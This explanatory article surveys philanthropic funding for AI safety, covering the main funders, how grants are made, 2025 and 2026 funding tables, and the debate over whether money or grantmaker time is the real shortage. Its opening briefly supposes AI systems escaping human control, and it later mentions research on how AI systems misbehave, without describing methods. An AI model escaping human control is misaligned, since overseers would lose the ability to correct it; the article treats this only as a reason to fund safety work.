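# Is AI safety underfunded by philanthropy, and what stands in the way of new funders?

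## Who funds AI safety and how the grants are made

AI safety is research, policy work and field-building meant to reduce severe or catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. People in the field worry, for example, that AI systems could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. Charitable donors pay for much of the work, and for about a decade most of their money came from a handful of people. The funder figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a grantmaking platform, add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

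People in the field disagree about whether philanthropy still gives too little. Many have long said it gives far too little for the size of the risk. Others think the shortage is of people who can find and judge good projects, that a few donors hold too much of the money and miss important work, or that the field is no longer neglected at all. In these debates, a *grantmaker* is a person who finds, investigates and recommends grants, and a *funder* is the organisation or donor that pays.

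### What the money buys

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, on its grants, and also advises other donors. In 2026 it made its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base sum, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. It will spend the money on researchers, access to AI models that help with the reasoning, and chips for small and medium-sized experiments. Its salaries are well above nonprofit and academic norms but do not match the shares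 that staff at the leading AI companies receive.

Most grants are far smaller. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), an open call for technical research, offered grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants could ask for access to commercial AI models, salaries for a project of six months to two years, start-up money for a university laboratory, or general support for an institute.

Policy grants fund people who study what governments could do and try to persuade them to do it. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), for example, offered about $10 million to researchers, writers and conveners working on the role of countries other than the United States and China. Other grants pay for training. The best-known programme, MATS, takes cohorts of around 100 scholars, and its organisers report that over 80% of alumni now work full-time in AI safety and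 security.

Most of this work has no obvious customer. If a researcher shows that a common training method leaves a model willing to deceive its users, every developer can use the result and so can every regulator, which makes it hard to sell. AI companies do employ safety researchers, and governments have begun to pay for some outside work, but a company has reasons not to look too hard for faults in its own product. LawZero, the laboratory that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, chose to be a nonprofit to keep clear of market and government pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. (The backers, as it happens, are two governments.)

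OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe, but acknowledges that outside researchers often struggle to do work that needs the newest models and a lot of computing. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pooled fund in which several donors combine their money and one team allocates it. The project has £27 million in all. Its first round drew more than 800 applications, from which UK AISI announced 60 grantees.

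### From private patrons to large programmes

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for AI in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. In 2005 the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned to AI's dangers. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, the field began with modest gifts from a small circle of private donors, and the investor Peter Thiel was MIRI's lead donor. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was the subject's first large academic centre.

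In 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, a very large gift by the standards of the time. The institute used it to run an open call for research proposals. Open Philanthropy also funded the call, and revisited its grant in *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). From 2016 it had its own AI programme as well. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that total spending on AI safety was still only about $9 million in 2017.

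In those years Open Philanthropy mostly funded training and young research centres, and let them choose their own direction. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the grants felt highly speculative, and both talent and a clear strategy were in short supply. In 2019, for example, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to the forerunner of MATS, then a side project of some Stanford students. The first MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff.

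Other donors joined over the following years. The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 and made small grants, many to individuals. By the early 2020s it was giving $5–6 million a year. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has financed the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. The FTX Future Fund made grants for a few months in 2022, until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed.

OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and both donors and applicants multiplied. Manifund opened in 2023, as did the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools several donors' money to fill urgent gaps. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) recalls that he struggled to find worthy applications when he evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, but found an abundance of them in 2024. The fund's grants rose from $33 million in 2023 to $41 million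 in 2024.

Funding from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, rose steeply later. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion for 2026 if the current pace continues. Commitments in August 2026 alone were $352 million. Two of the reasons it gives are that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that organisations need time to grow before new donors' money reaches them. The funder's technical team had also decided in early 2025 that the field now had enough promising research directions but too little money and talent. That team's grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

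### One grant, from application to renewal

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself. Luke Muehlhauser, who makes AI grants there, describes three sources of grants in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026): proposals that come in, renewals for existing grantees, and new organisations that staff help create. In the third, called active grantmaking, staff decide what project should exist and then recruit someone to start it. A grant under an open call is easier to follow from outside because the applicant sees each step.

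Applicants to Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical research first wrote a 300-word expression of interest and could expect a reply within two weeks. If the reply was encouraging, they submitted a full proposal with research plans, a timeline and a budget. For a small grant, Open Philanthropy usually needed only the proposal and a short video call to reach a decision. It aimed to decide within roughly two months of receiving the proposal.

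According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, one staff member, the investigator, asks what the applicant wants to do, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and how the applicant would use grants of different sizes. A typical investigation lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. A complex or multi-year grant usually takes four to six months. The investigator then writes up the case for a manager and senior leadership, who discuss it and normally decide within a week or two.

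Grantmakers judge a proposal against a *funding bar*, the minimum expected good per dollar that the funder will accept. In principle, Coefficient Giving sets its budgets so that one more dollar does about the same good in any of its funds. If another dollar would do more good in one fund than in another, money should move to that fund until the difference disappears. Funding decisions therefore depend on marginal cost-effectiveness, the good that the next dollar does, rather than on the average over everything an organisation has spent.

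How large a grant an applicant could use matters for the same reason. Suppose a laboratory has only $2 million worth of projects that meet the funder's bar. Its *room for more funding* is then $2 million, however good its past work. If the funder lowers the bar, the laboratory has more room. An organisation can also lack money even when its main funder thinks well of it. Muehlhauser lists several reasons: the extra spending would do some good but fall below the bar, the organisation has become able to use more money since its last grant, its renewal is waiting in a queue, or it wants money from someone else so as not to depend on one donor.

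The company that employs most of Coefficient Giving's staff generally doesn't pay grants itself. Once a grant is approved internally, the company recommends it to Coefficient Giving's own grantmaking entity or to an outside partner such as Good Ventures, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust, which does the legal checks before any money is released. More than 99.5% of recommended grants go through.

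The last two partners named are large hosts of *donor-advised funds*, which are accounts at US charities. Donors get a tax deduction as soon as they put money in, and can recommend grants from their account later, with no deadline. US tax law also affects grant recipients, especially policy groups. Gifts to a *501(c)(3)* organisation are deductible, but the law limits how much it may lobby. A *501(c)(4)* organisation may lobby freely, but gifts to it are not deductible. A research institute will normally be a 501(c)(3), while a group that mainly wants to get a bill passed has reason to be a 501(c)(4).

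Payment takes a little longer. In 2024 the median wait was 22 days for US nonprofits and individuals, 50 days for US universities and 76 days for universities abroad. After payment, the investigator commonly checks in every six months by call or form, and doesn't ask for a formal report for most grants.

If the grant is renewable, a new investigation starts as the grant nears its end, with more weight on what the grantee has achieved. Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, published by its farm-animal team, gives the fullest account of this stage. The team commits to starting at least three months before the money runs out and asks for evidence of progress towards the first grant's goals. Grantees it turns down often get one more year of funding at the same level. In AI safety, recent renewals have drawn attention mostly for their size. Epoch AI, which collects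 data on AI progress, got $68 million over three years, more than double what it had received over the previous four.

Senior leaders used to be more involved in approving grants. In 2017 Open Philanthropy required its leaders, Holden Karnofsky and Cari Tuna, to understand and agree with the case for at least half of each programme officer's grantmaking. By September 2026 a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Resolution waited six weeks for its $160 million. The drawback of that speed is that more now depends on the judgement of one or two people.

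### Four other routes

Longview Philanthropy is a *donor adviser*, which means it recommends grants to donors, who make the final decision. It works out a giving strategy with each client who gives at least $1 million a year, then looks for projects that fit. It also runs pooled funds, including a Frontier AI Fund that supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Smaller donors could give to its Emerging Challenges Fund, which is now closing. By Longview's count, that fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025. Coefficient Giving does similar work alongside its own grantmaking. When its AI governance call draws strong applications, they may go to Good Ventures or to any of more than 20 other philanthropists it tells about funding opportunities.

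At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, several evaluators, called recommenders, judge the same applications, and an algorithm combines their views. The fund calls this the S-process, for "simulation process". For every application, each recommender draws up a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do given how much the applicant already has. The algorithm then goes through the recommenders in turn, allocating a slice of money according to each one's curves (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

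Suppose a recommender rates the first dollar to laboratory A at 10 points, with the value falling in a straight line to zero at $1 million. She rates the first dollar to laboratory B at 6 points, falling to zero at $600,000. All her money goes to A until A has $400,000, when the value of its next dollar has dropped to 6, the same as B's first. After that, she splits her money evenly between them. Money from other recommenders counts toward these totals, so if a colleague has already given A $400,000, she splits her money evenly from the start.

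One effect is that a single recommender who rates a project very highly can get it a grant that the others would not have made. The 2025 round had twelve recommenders, nine of them named in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), and was to distribute $34.92 million of Tallinn's money. The curves are also useful after the round. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond what Tallinn was paying for, so that other donors could see who had room for more funding.

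The result can be hard to predict. For 2026, Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder, and recommendations in the main round totaled $63.13 million, against an advance estimate of $14–28 million. One of the round's three tracks, on freedom, accounted for $31.22 million, against an estimate of $2–4 million. The method is also limited by what the recommenders know. Mowshowitz put in well over the required hours in 2024 and 2025, but still could not seriously investigate all the promising applications and relied heavily on rules of thumb.

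In *regranting*, a donor gives a budget to someone who knows the field well, the regrantor, who decides how to grant it without a committee. On Manifund, applicants post proposals publicly, and regrantors and ordinary donors choose among them, sometimes within days. Individual grants run up to $500,000. Between January and the start of November 2026, about 167 projects received $7.05 million through the platform. One regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, leads a $500,000 fund there, with most grants between $25,000 and $150,000 and a target of deciding within a week.

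BlueDot Impact began in 2022 as a training organisation and now makes very small grants very quickly. Applying for one of its Rapid Grants, worth up to $20,000, takes about 15 minutes, and a decision takes five days on average. By 1 November 2026 it had made 1,181 of these grants, averaging roughly $3,000 each. Its grants for people moving into full-time safety work are larger, averaging about $59,000 over 95 grants, and decisions on them take 12 days. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025. In September 2026 it also handed its own career-transition programme over to BlueDot, with a grant to support it, so a good part of the money still comes from Coefficient Giving even though applicants now deal with BlueDot.

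### The main funders in 2025 and 2026

The table gives Manifund's figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 giving | Expected 2026 giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Adviser to Good Ventures and other donors | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donor adviser with some pooled funds | 60 | 200 |
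| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | UK-based pooled fund, active in Europe and Asia | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn's fund, with Moskovitz from 2026 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Grant rounds on a redesigned S-process, new in 2026 | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund for urgent gaps | about 15 | 40 |
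| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation with small fast grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | about 10 |
| Manifund | Public proposals and regranting | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Sum of the rows** | | **566.2** | **1,852** |

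The sums include some money twice. Coefficient Giving's grants to BlueDot can appear in both funders' rows, the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. But even if every dollar in the BlueDot, Manifund, Lightcone Commons and Transformative AI Fund rows were already counted elsewhere, the 2026 sum would fall by only $68 million, less than 4%.

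The estimates are a bigger problem, because four rows that make up 35% of the 2026 sum are forecasts or targets rather than counts of grants. The OpenAI Foundation had published no list of its AI grants by November, and the programme in question also covers biological and cyber defence and the effects of AI on young people. Longview's $200 million was a goal in hiring material that it has since taken down. Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million across all its interests, which include animal welfare. Astralis had raised or directed more than $60 million by August and hoped to reach about $100 million by the end of the year.

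Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 sum, but its total depends on which grants are counted. Manifund's figure of $409 million for 2025 combines $324.3 million from Coefficient Giving's AI fund with $85 million from its fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's own figure for technical safety, security and field-building that year is $351 million. The figures differ partly because its public database leaves out some grants. In a hiring notice in spring 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) said the $1 billion covered both AI safety and catastrophic biological risk. By September it expected to pass $1 billion on AI alone and counted biosecurity separately, so the figure in the table is probably not too high.

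The table shows funding growing a little over threefold between the two years, which somewhat overstates the growth. It has no 2025 entry for Astralis, which gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months, some of which probably belongs in that year. Manifund also leaves several sources out of the table for both years, such as the $7.08 million that the Future of Life Institute granted in 2025 and the computing that NVIDIA promised to UK research in October 2026, which NVIDIA values at $250 million over five years.

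## The view that AI safety is badly underfunded

People who hold this view believe that useful work on severe AI risks is not getting done for lack of money, so one more donor could do an unusual amount of good. Part of their case is an economic argument that there would be reason to expect too little spending on these risks even if everyone agreed on how large they are.

### Why companies and governments leave a gap

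Safety research is largely what economists call a *public good*, something people can use without paying and without leaving less for others. A laboratory that publishes a safety result bears the whole cost but gets a small part of the benefit.

Suppose a research programme costs $10 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, spread equally over twenty countries. Each country gains $5 million, so none would fund it alone, although together they would gain ten times what they spent. Each also has reason to hope that the others will pay.

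A simple model gives a rough estimate of the shortfall. Suppose total spending is *G* and one more dollar is worth *a*/*G* to each of *n* countries, so that its value halves whenever spending doubles. A country that counts only its own benefit stops paying when *a*/*G* falls to $1, at *G* = *a*. For the group, spending is worthwhile until the combined benefit, *na*/*G*, falls to $1, at *G* = *na*. Twenty equal countries acting in their own interest would therefore spend a total of one twentieth of the efficient amount. If the benefit is shared unequally, the country with the largest share sets the total. If that share is a quarter, the country will pay for a quarter of the efficient amount and the others will pay nothing.

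Companies are in the same position relative to their competitors and the public. Governments also fail to account for people not yet born, who would share the benefit but can't vote or pay tax.

Some safety work can be sold, though. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites Theorem, which began as a research nonprofit and is now a startup backed by the investor Y Combinator. Theorem develops ways to prove that AI-written code behaves as intended. But the paper also cites Epoch AI, which uses grants to produce public data on AI progress because there is often little commercial incentive to do so.

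The argument is also weaker for philanthropists than for companies or states. A donor who cares equally about everyone counts the whole $100 million, not a twentieth of it, and in principle keeps giving until the money would do more good elsewhere. Donors can still free-ride on one another. If two donors like the same project, each would rather the other paid, since that leaves more for something else, and the project may be delayed as a result. Lightcone Commons, which runs grant rounds for several funders at once, offers them a way to split the cost fairly. Public-goods reasoning therefore explains why companies and states leave safety work to donors, but it can't establish that donors are giving too little. Establishing that requires looking at the projects that still lack funding.

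### Coefficient Giving's call for more funders

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving, under its old name, published its call, which describes efforts to reduce AI risks as profoundly underfunded. It starts with evidence that the dangers are getting closer. GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, had reached the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical misuse. In a survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if an AI system matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests. Within months of the survey, leading models reached some of those capabilities.

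The call gives four reasons for wanting more donors. Some excellent projects fall outside what Good Ventures will support, such as certain conservative groups working on AI policy. Many organisations, especially in policy, need a variety of funders to be effective. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures also provide so much of the money that their mistakes go uncorrected unless other donors fund different work. Finally, the field as a whole gets too little money for the size of the risk; Coefficient Giving estimates that it receives about a twentieth of what philanthropists give to climate work.

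Coefficient Giving was slow to act on its view that better AI models had raised the returns to technical safety research, and by 2025 it was trying to catch up. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been funding some of that research independently.

A donation can also attract an unofficial match, because many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. If a group limits Good Ventures to about half its budget, a dollar from another donor lets it accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures. Only part of that second dollar's effect is a gain, since Good Ventures would otherwise have spent it on something else. If that other use were 80% as good, the outside donor's dollar would have the effect of $1.20 rather than $2.

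Only the call's comparison of funding with the size of the risk addresses whether total funding is too low. Someone could accept everything else in the call and still think the field has enough money, provided more of it came from other donors. Coefficient Giving supports its claim about total funding by saying there is more to fund than there used to be, because newer AI models have given safety researchers better tools, many more qualified people want to do the work, and politicians are more willing to listen. It also says it can usually point outside donors to projects two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants.

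Coefficient Giving sees more of the field's budgets than almost anyone, so its judgement deserves weight. But it was also recruiting donors of at least $250,000 a year to advise. The field has also grown since its call, with Coefficient Giving's own commitments to AI safety on course to roughly triple between 2025 and 2026.

### The case for giving early

In May 2026, with much larger sums expected from AI fortunes, some people in the field argued that donors should give sooner, because a dollar in 2026 would buy more than a dollar in 2028. Even ten times the money in 2028 couldn't make up for the lost time, because a new policy institute needs years to earn the trust of officials and journalists, and people moving into safety research need mentoring before they do useful work.

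Political opportunities also pass whether or not funders are ready. Proponents of more funding cited the US midterm elections, now past, and the Trump administration's unsettled position on AI. The first groups to frame an issue can set the terms of later debate. If transformative AI arrives before the end of the decade, money given in 2029 may come too late to matter.

Early donors may also influence where later money goes. Large new funders will have few staff at first and will mostly look for organisations that already exist. A donor who puts $200,000 into starting one in 2026 could give a later funder an organisation to expand with $20 million. Most new organisations won't get that far, so early donors have to accept many failures.

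A donor could also keep her money invested and give it later. If her investments double in two years, she can give two dollars in 2028 for every dollar she holds back, so giving now is better only if a dollar in 2026 does more than twice as much good as a dollar in 2028. A donor with shares in an AI company might reasonably expect growth like that. She would also know more in 2028 about which research had worked. Those who want her to hurry reply that giving too early does much less harm than giving too late. That argument is persuasive if transformative AI is three years away, but much less so if it is fifteen years away.

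Waiting also carries a financial risk, because many of the field's donors hold wealth tied to AI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund's founder, Austin Chen (2026), asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude and would have guessed higher. A 10% chance of losing 80% is an expected loss of 8%, which is a weak reason to hurry by itself. Another comment was that safety funding might be worth much less after a crash anyway, presumably because AI progress would have slowed.

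### Who applies and who gets a grant

People who think the field lacks money often point to the number of applicants that funders turn away. The table shows four open rounds, with figures from Manifund, *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*, UK AISI and *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). The ACX programme, run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, isn't limited to AI safety.

| Round | Applications | Favourable first review | Funded | Share funded |
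|---|---|---|---|---|
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 581 | 91 endorsed | 33 | 5.7% |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, 2026 | over 100 | about a quarter | 8 | under 8% |
| UK Alignment Project, first round | over 800 | 101 shortlisted | 60 | under 7.5% |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | no figure | 42 | 6.4% |

The first grantmaking.ai round is the clearest case of small projects looking for money. The platform, housed at Manifund, lets applicants post proposals where many donors can see them. Anton Makiievskyi, an individual donor, put up $1 million for the round. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, the organisers offered $5,000 to $50,000 per project because they thought small grants got the least attention from existing funders. They screened out 143 of the 581 applications. The 33 grants averaged $30,303.

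The Corrigibility Research Fund is smaller and narrower. Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it, including by pointing out its own flaws. Max Harms, an alignment researcher and the fund's sole manager, had between $50,000 and $150,000 to give away. Applicants asked for about $2.5 million, and he awarded $132,000. He named nine runners-up, hoping other funders would consider them, and wrote that many more applicants deserved funding.

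### How good the unfunded projects are

A long list of rejections is, by itself, weak evidence of underfunding. Any funder with a minimum standard will reject some applicants, and a fund that advertises widely will reject more. The four rounds had very different budgets and subjects, yet each funded between about 5% and 8% of applicants. The field is underfunded only if the best projects left out would do more good than anything else donors could do with the money.

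The rejections also can't be added up, because the same project can be on several lists. Harms sent many of his unsuccessful applicants to Lightcone Commons, which also imports applications from grantmaking.ai and Manifund. Applying now takes little effort. In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, Harms complains of proposals that AI had obviously written, some of them possibly from AI agents whose owners had told them to find money.

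The applications that reviewers endorsed are more informative, and they involve small sums. If all 33 projects that grantmaking.ai funded were among the 91 endorsed, it left 58 endorsed projects unfunded. Funding all 58 at the average grant size would have cost about $1.8 million, roughly a thousandth of the field's 2026 funding as estimated from Manifund's figures. A large funder might also have disagreed with the endorsements. One commenter on the round's announcement wrote that there seemed to be more money than great applicants.

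According to his notes on the corrigibility round, Harms initially rated about 75% of applications not promising, 15% promising and 10% very promising. He then had Claude assess each one separately. The two assessments differed on whether an application had promise in about a fifth of cases, and Harms adopted Claude's, which was usually harsher, more often than he kept his own. By his counts, the share with any promise fell from about 25% to about 20%. At the average request of $30,000, twenty promising projects would cost around $600,000, and he had $132,000.

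Even the funded projects were speculative. Harms warned that many grantees were newcomers who might well deliver nothing important. One got $1,500 for a pilot study, which Harms described as mostly a bet that the applicant, a physician, would move towards safety work. He also argued that middling applicants should usually get nothing, because most of the value comes from a few exceptional successes. On that view, the next twelve projects on his list may have been worth much less than the first eight.

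The more serious shortage in Harms's funding round may have been among the people he did fund, which counts of rejected applicants don't measure. He gave $20,000 to Principled Agents, a new research group led by Rubi Hudson, mainly to keep it going and to encourage bigger funders to step in. He gave the same amount to Florian Dietz, an independent researcher with a good track record, and hoped someone else would provide more.

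In 2023 an evaluator for the Lightspeed Grants round compared applications more directly with a funding bar. Around 600 applicants asked for about $150 million. He found $15–20 million of grants as good as those he would have made in earlier rounds at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, and thought he would have found another $5–10 million with more time. He expected the round to pay out $5–10 million. This is good evidence of a shortage in 2023, even though about seven-eighths of the money requested was for projects he hadn't found good enough.

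Open rounds provide little evidence about larger organisations, which usually raise money through direct contact with funders. Zvi Mowshowitz found even more high-quality applications at the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 than the year before, and many of those organisations were growing beyond what the fund could support. Forethought, which studies how society could manage the arrival of AI far more capable than people, is one group that could use more money. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) reports that the group had enough for its basic budget until mid-December 2026 but wanted $3.9 million to expand, partly into work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. It was hiring and had strong candidates, but thought it might have to take on fewer than it should.

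Longview and Coefficient Giving had both evaluated and endorsed Forethought and were recommending it to other donors. Its funding gap is therefore much stronger evidence of underfunding than a rejected proposal from an unknown applicant. Still, neither funder had closed the gap itself. Forethought said this was because its work is unusual and the private donors who share its outlook don't give on a large enough scale. The expansion might also not have met the two funders' standards.

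Funding has grown a great deal since then. According to Manifund, Lightcone Commons at first expected to distribute $15–25 million in its opening round, but by 1 November 2026 it expected about $45 million. Evaluators evidently found uses for the extra money, which suggests that good projects had been waiting for funding, although the evaluators may also have lowered their standards. *Open Thread 451*, a September 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, said that billionaires were now funding most of the obvious things. It made exceptions for some partisan organisations and, especially, political candidates, who can't accept certain kinds of institutional money and need small donors.

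More money alone would not have produced some of the work Harms most wanted to fund. Almost nobody proposed philosophical research on corrigibility, attempts to define it mathematically, or studies of how training for it might affect the welfare of AI systems.

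## The view that people to find and judge projects are scarcer than money

Some funders agree that good projects lack money but blame a shortage of staff to find and check them. Luke Muehlhauser argued this in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post recruiting for Coefficient Giving. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, through investments as well as grants, and that a tiny number of advisers would have to find uses for most of it. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

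Julian Hazell, who had recently left Muehlhauser's team, estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants full-time. He spent twenty minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Counting programme leaders and advisers would raise it to 70–90. If 30 to 60 people handled all the giving in Manifund's table, each was responsible for about $9–19 million in 2025, and the same number would have to handle $31–62 million each in 2026.

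Hazell also said that at Coefficient Giving he regularly saw proposals that plausibly met the bar get rejected or wait too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide, warns that much of the new money might take years to reach projects for the same reason. These accounts aren't independent, because Muehlhauser, Hazell and the guide's author have all worked at Coefficient Giving, which is also 80,000 Hours' main funder. They know the backlog of proposals better than outsiders do, but Muehlhauser and Hazell were trying to fill jobs there or at similar funders, and the guide promotes grantmaking as a career.

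Money granted a year late still does some good. If a year's delay makes a grant do 20% less good, delaying $30 million by a year is equivalent to losing $6 million, which is much less than one might infer from Muehlhauser's figure. The loss is larger if the funder never catches up, because unspent money accumulates each year. Most of the $30 million a year could then arrive too late to matter.

### What happened when one team tripled

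The main evidence for the staffing view comes from Coefficient Giving's technical safety team. Jake Mendel, who joined the team in November 2024, described its growth a year later in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025). The team had tripled in size in a year and now had three grant investigators. It made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to make more than $140 million in 2025. Mendel wrote that the team thought the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed about the same.

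If the team had already been funding nearly everything good, the new staff would have had to fund weaker projects, and the average would have dropped. An unchanged distribution would mean that the new staff found excellent grants about as often as the team had before, and that no one had been available to make those grants earlier. For example, one of Mendel's colleagues commented that without Mendel, the team would have made fewer and less valuable grants in theory and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The colleague knew those subjects much less well than Mendel did.

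The headcount and dollar figures are easy to trust, but the judgement about impact is much weaker evidence because it came from the people who had chosen the grants, in a post advertising jobs on their team. Mendel gave no scores and described no method for judging impact. Many of the 2025 grants had been running for only a few months, so the team mostly had to compare its expectations for them with what it had expected from earlier grants.

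The tripling of the technical team's giving in 2025 doesn't show how much an additional person achieves, because other things changed that year too. According to Coefficient Giving, a detailed open call contributed to the increase, and a quicker approval process for that call let the team move faster. Better AI models had also made experimental safety research more productive, so there may have been more good projects to fund. Still, the eventual total covered more than 200 grants, which a single investigator could hardly have handled.

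Giving has since grown faster than the staffing argument alone would predict. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that its AI grants might not increase dramatically that year because creating new organisations takes so much staff time. By September, Coefficient Giving was on track to give more than $1 billion. It had shortened its investigations, and it reports that most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made for catastrophic risks date from 2026. One gives Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, more than $70 million over two years.

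A funder short of staff can therefore still give away a lot of money by making larger grants to groups it knows, but it can't as easily look into many new ones. In September, Coefficient Giving still described staff time as the main limit on its impact.

### Why groups that funders know still lack money

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had trouble reconciling the staffing argument with how easily he could think of organisations to fund. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, he named five that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The first three study what AI systems can do and how they misbehave, and Tarbell supports journalism about AI. He offered the list as a quick illustration he hadn't thought through.

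Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he has sometimes been a recommender. The fund hires people part-time for a month or two to direct millions of dollars, using common-sense judgements about which groups seem good and short of money. He argued that either this works, and Coefficient Giving ought to be able to do the same, or it doesn't, and the fund is doing harm and should stop.

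Muehlhauser declined to discuss the five groups individually, but said that a group Coefficient Giving admires may still lack money because it wants other donors, because its extra work falls below the funding bar, or because nobody has had time to investigate whether to renew its grant or whether it could now use more. Julia Wise, another commenter, added that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of Alexander's examples, most of them within the past year.

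Of these explanations, only the lack of time to investigate directly supports Muehlhauser's case. A group that wants to rely less on Coefficient Giving needs another donor, so a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving can't help it much. If a group's extra work falls below the funding bar, the gap isn't evidence of a shortage of money or staff, unless the bar is too high. We can't say how much of Alexander's $50 million is due to the shortage of grantmakers without knowing which explanation fits each group. A commenter called Larks suggested that Coefficient Giving share this information with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so that the fund could spend its own money where it was most useful.

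Muehlhauser answered the point about the fund by saying that, as far as he knew, nearly all of its grants went to people who had applied. His own team would probably spend most of the staff time it gained from the hiring round on strategy and active grantmaking, and active grantmaking takes far more time and background knowledge than judging applications. He also doubted some of the fund's grantees because of things he knew about them, and wondered whether evaluators with more time would have decided differently. The difference between the two kinds of work resolves much of Alexander's puzzle and makes the post's main claim narrower than it first appears, since part-time evaluators could do well with applications and still be unable to do the job Muehlhauser was hiring for.

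Grantmakers short of evaluators could also investigate each proposal less thoroughly. A commenter who posts as Buhl asked why Coefficient Giving didn't do this instead of hiring. Suppose a grantmaker can make 40 grants a year carefully or 80 quickly, and the quick ones do 80% as much good on average. The 80 quick grants do as much good as 64 careful ones, so working quickly is better if there are 80 proposals worth funding and enough money to fund them. If there are only 40, the time saved doesn't lead to any more worthwhile grants.

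Hazell replied in June 2026 that, as far as he could tell, funders across the field had already become less demanding than a year earlier. Some people now worry that funders are not demanding enough. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (Young, 2026), Young suspects a return to the freewheeling regranting of 2022 and asks which grants from that period did the most harm. A few harmful grants could cancel the gain in the example above, and these are the grants a hurried investigator is most likely to miss.

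### Twenty-eight workers for every grantmaker

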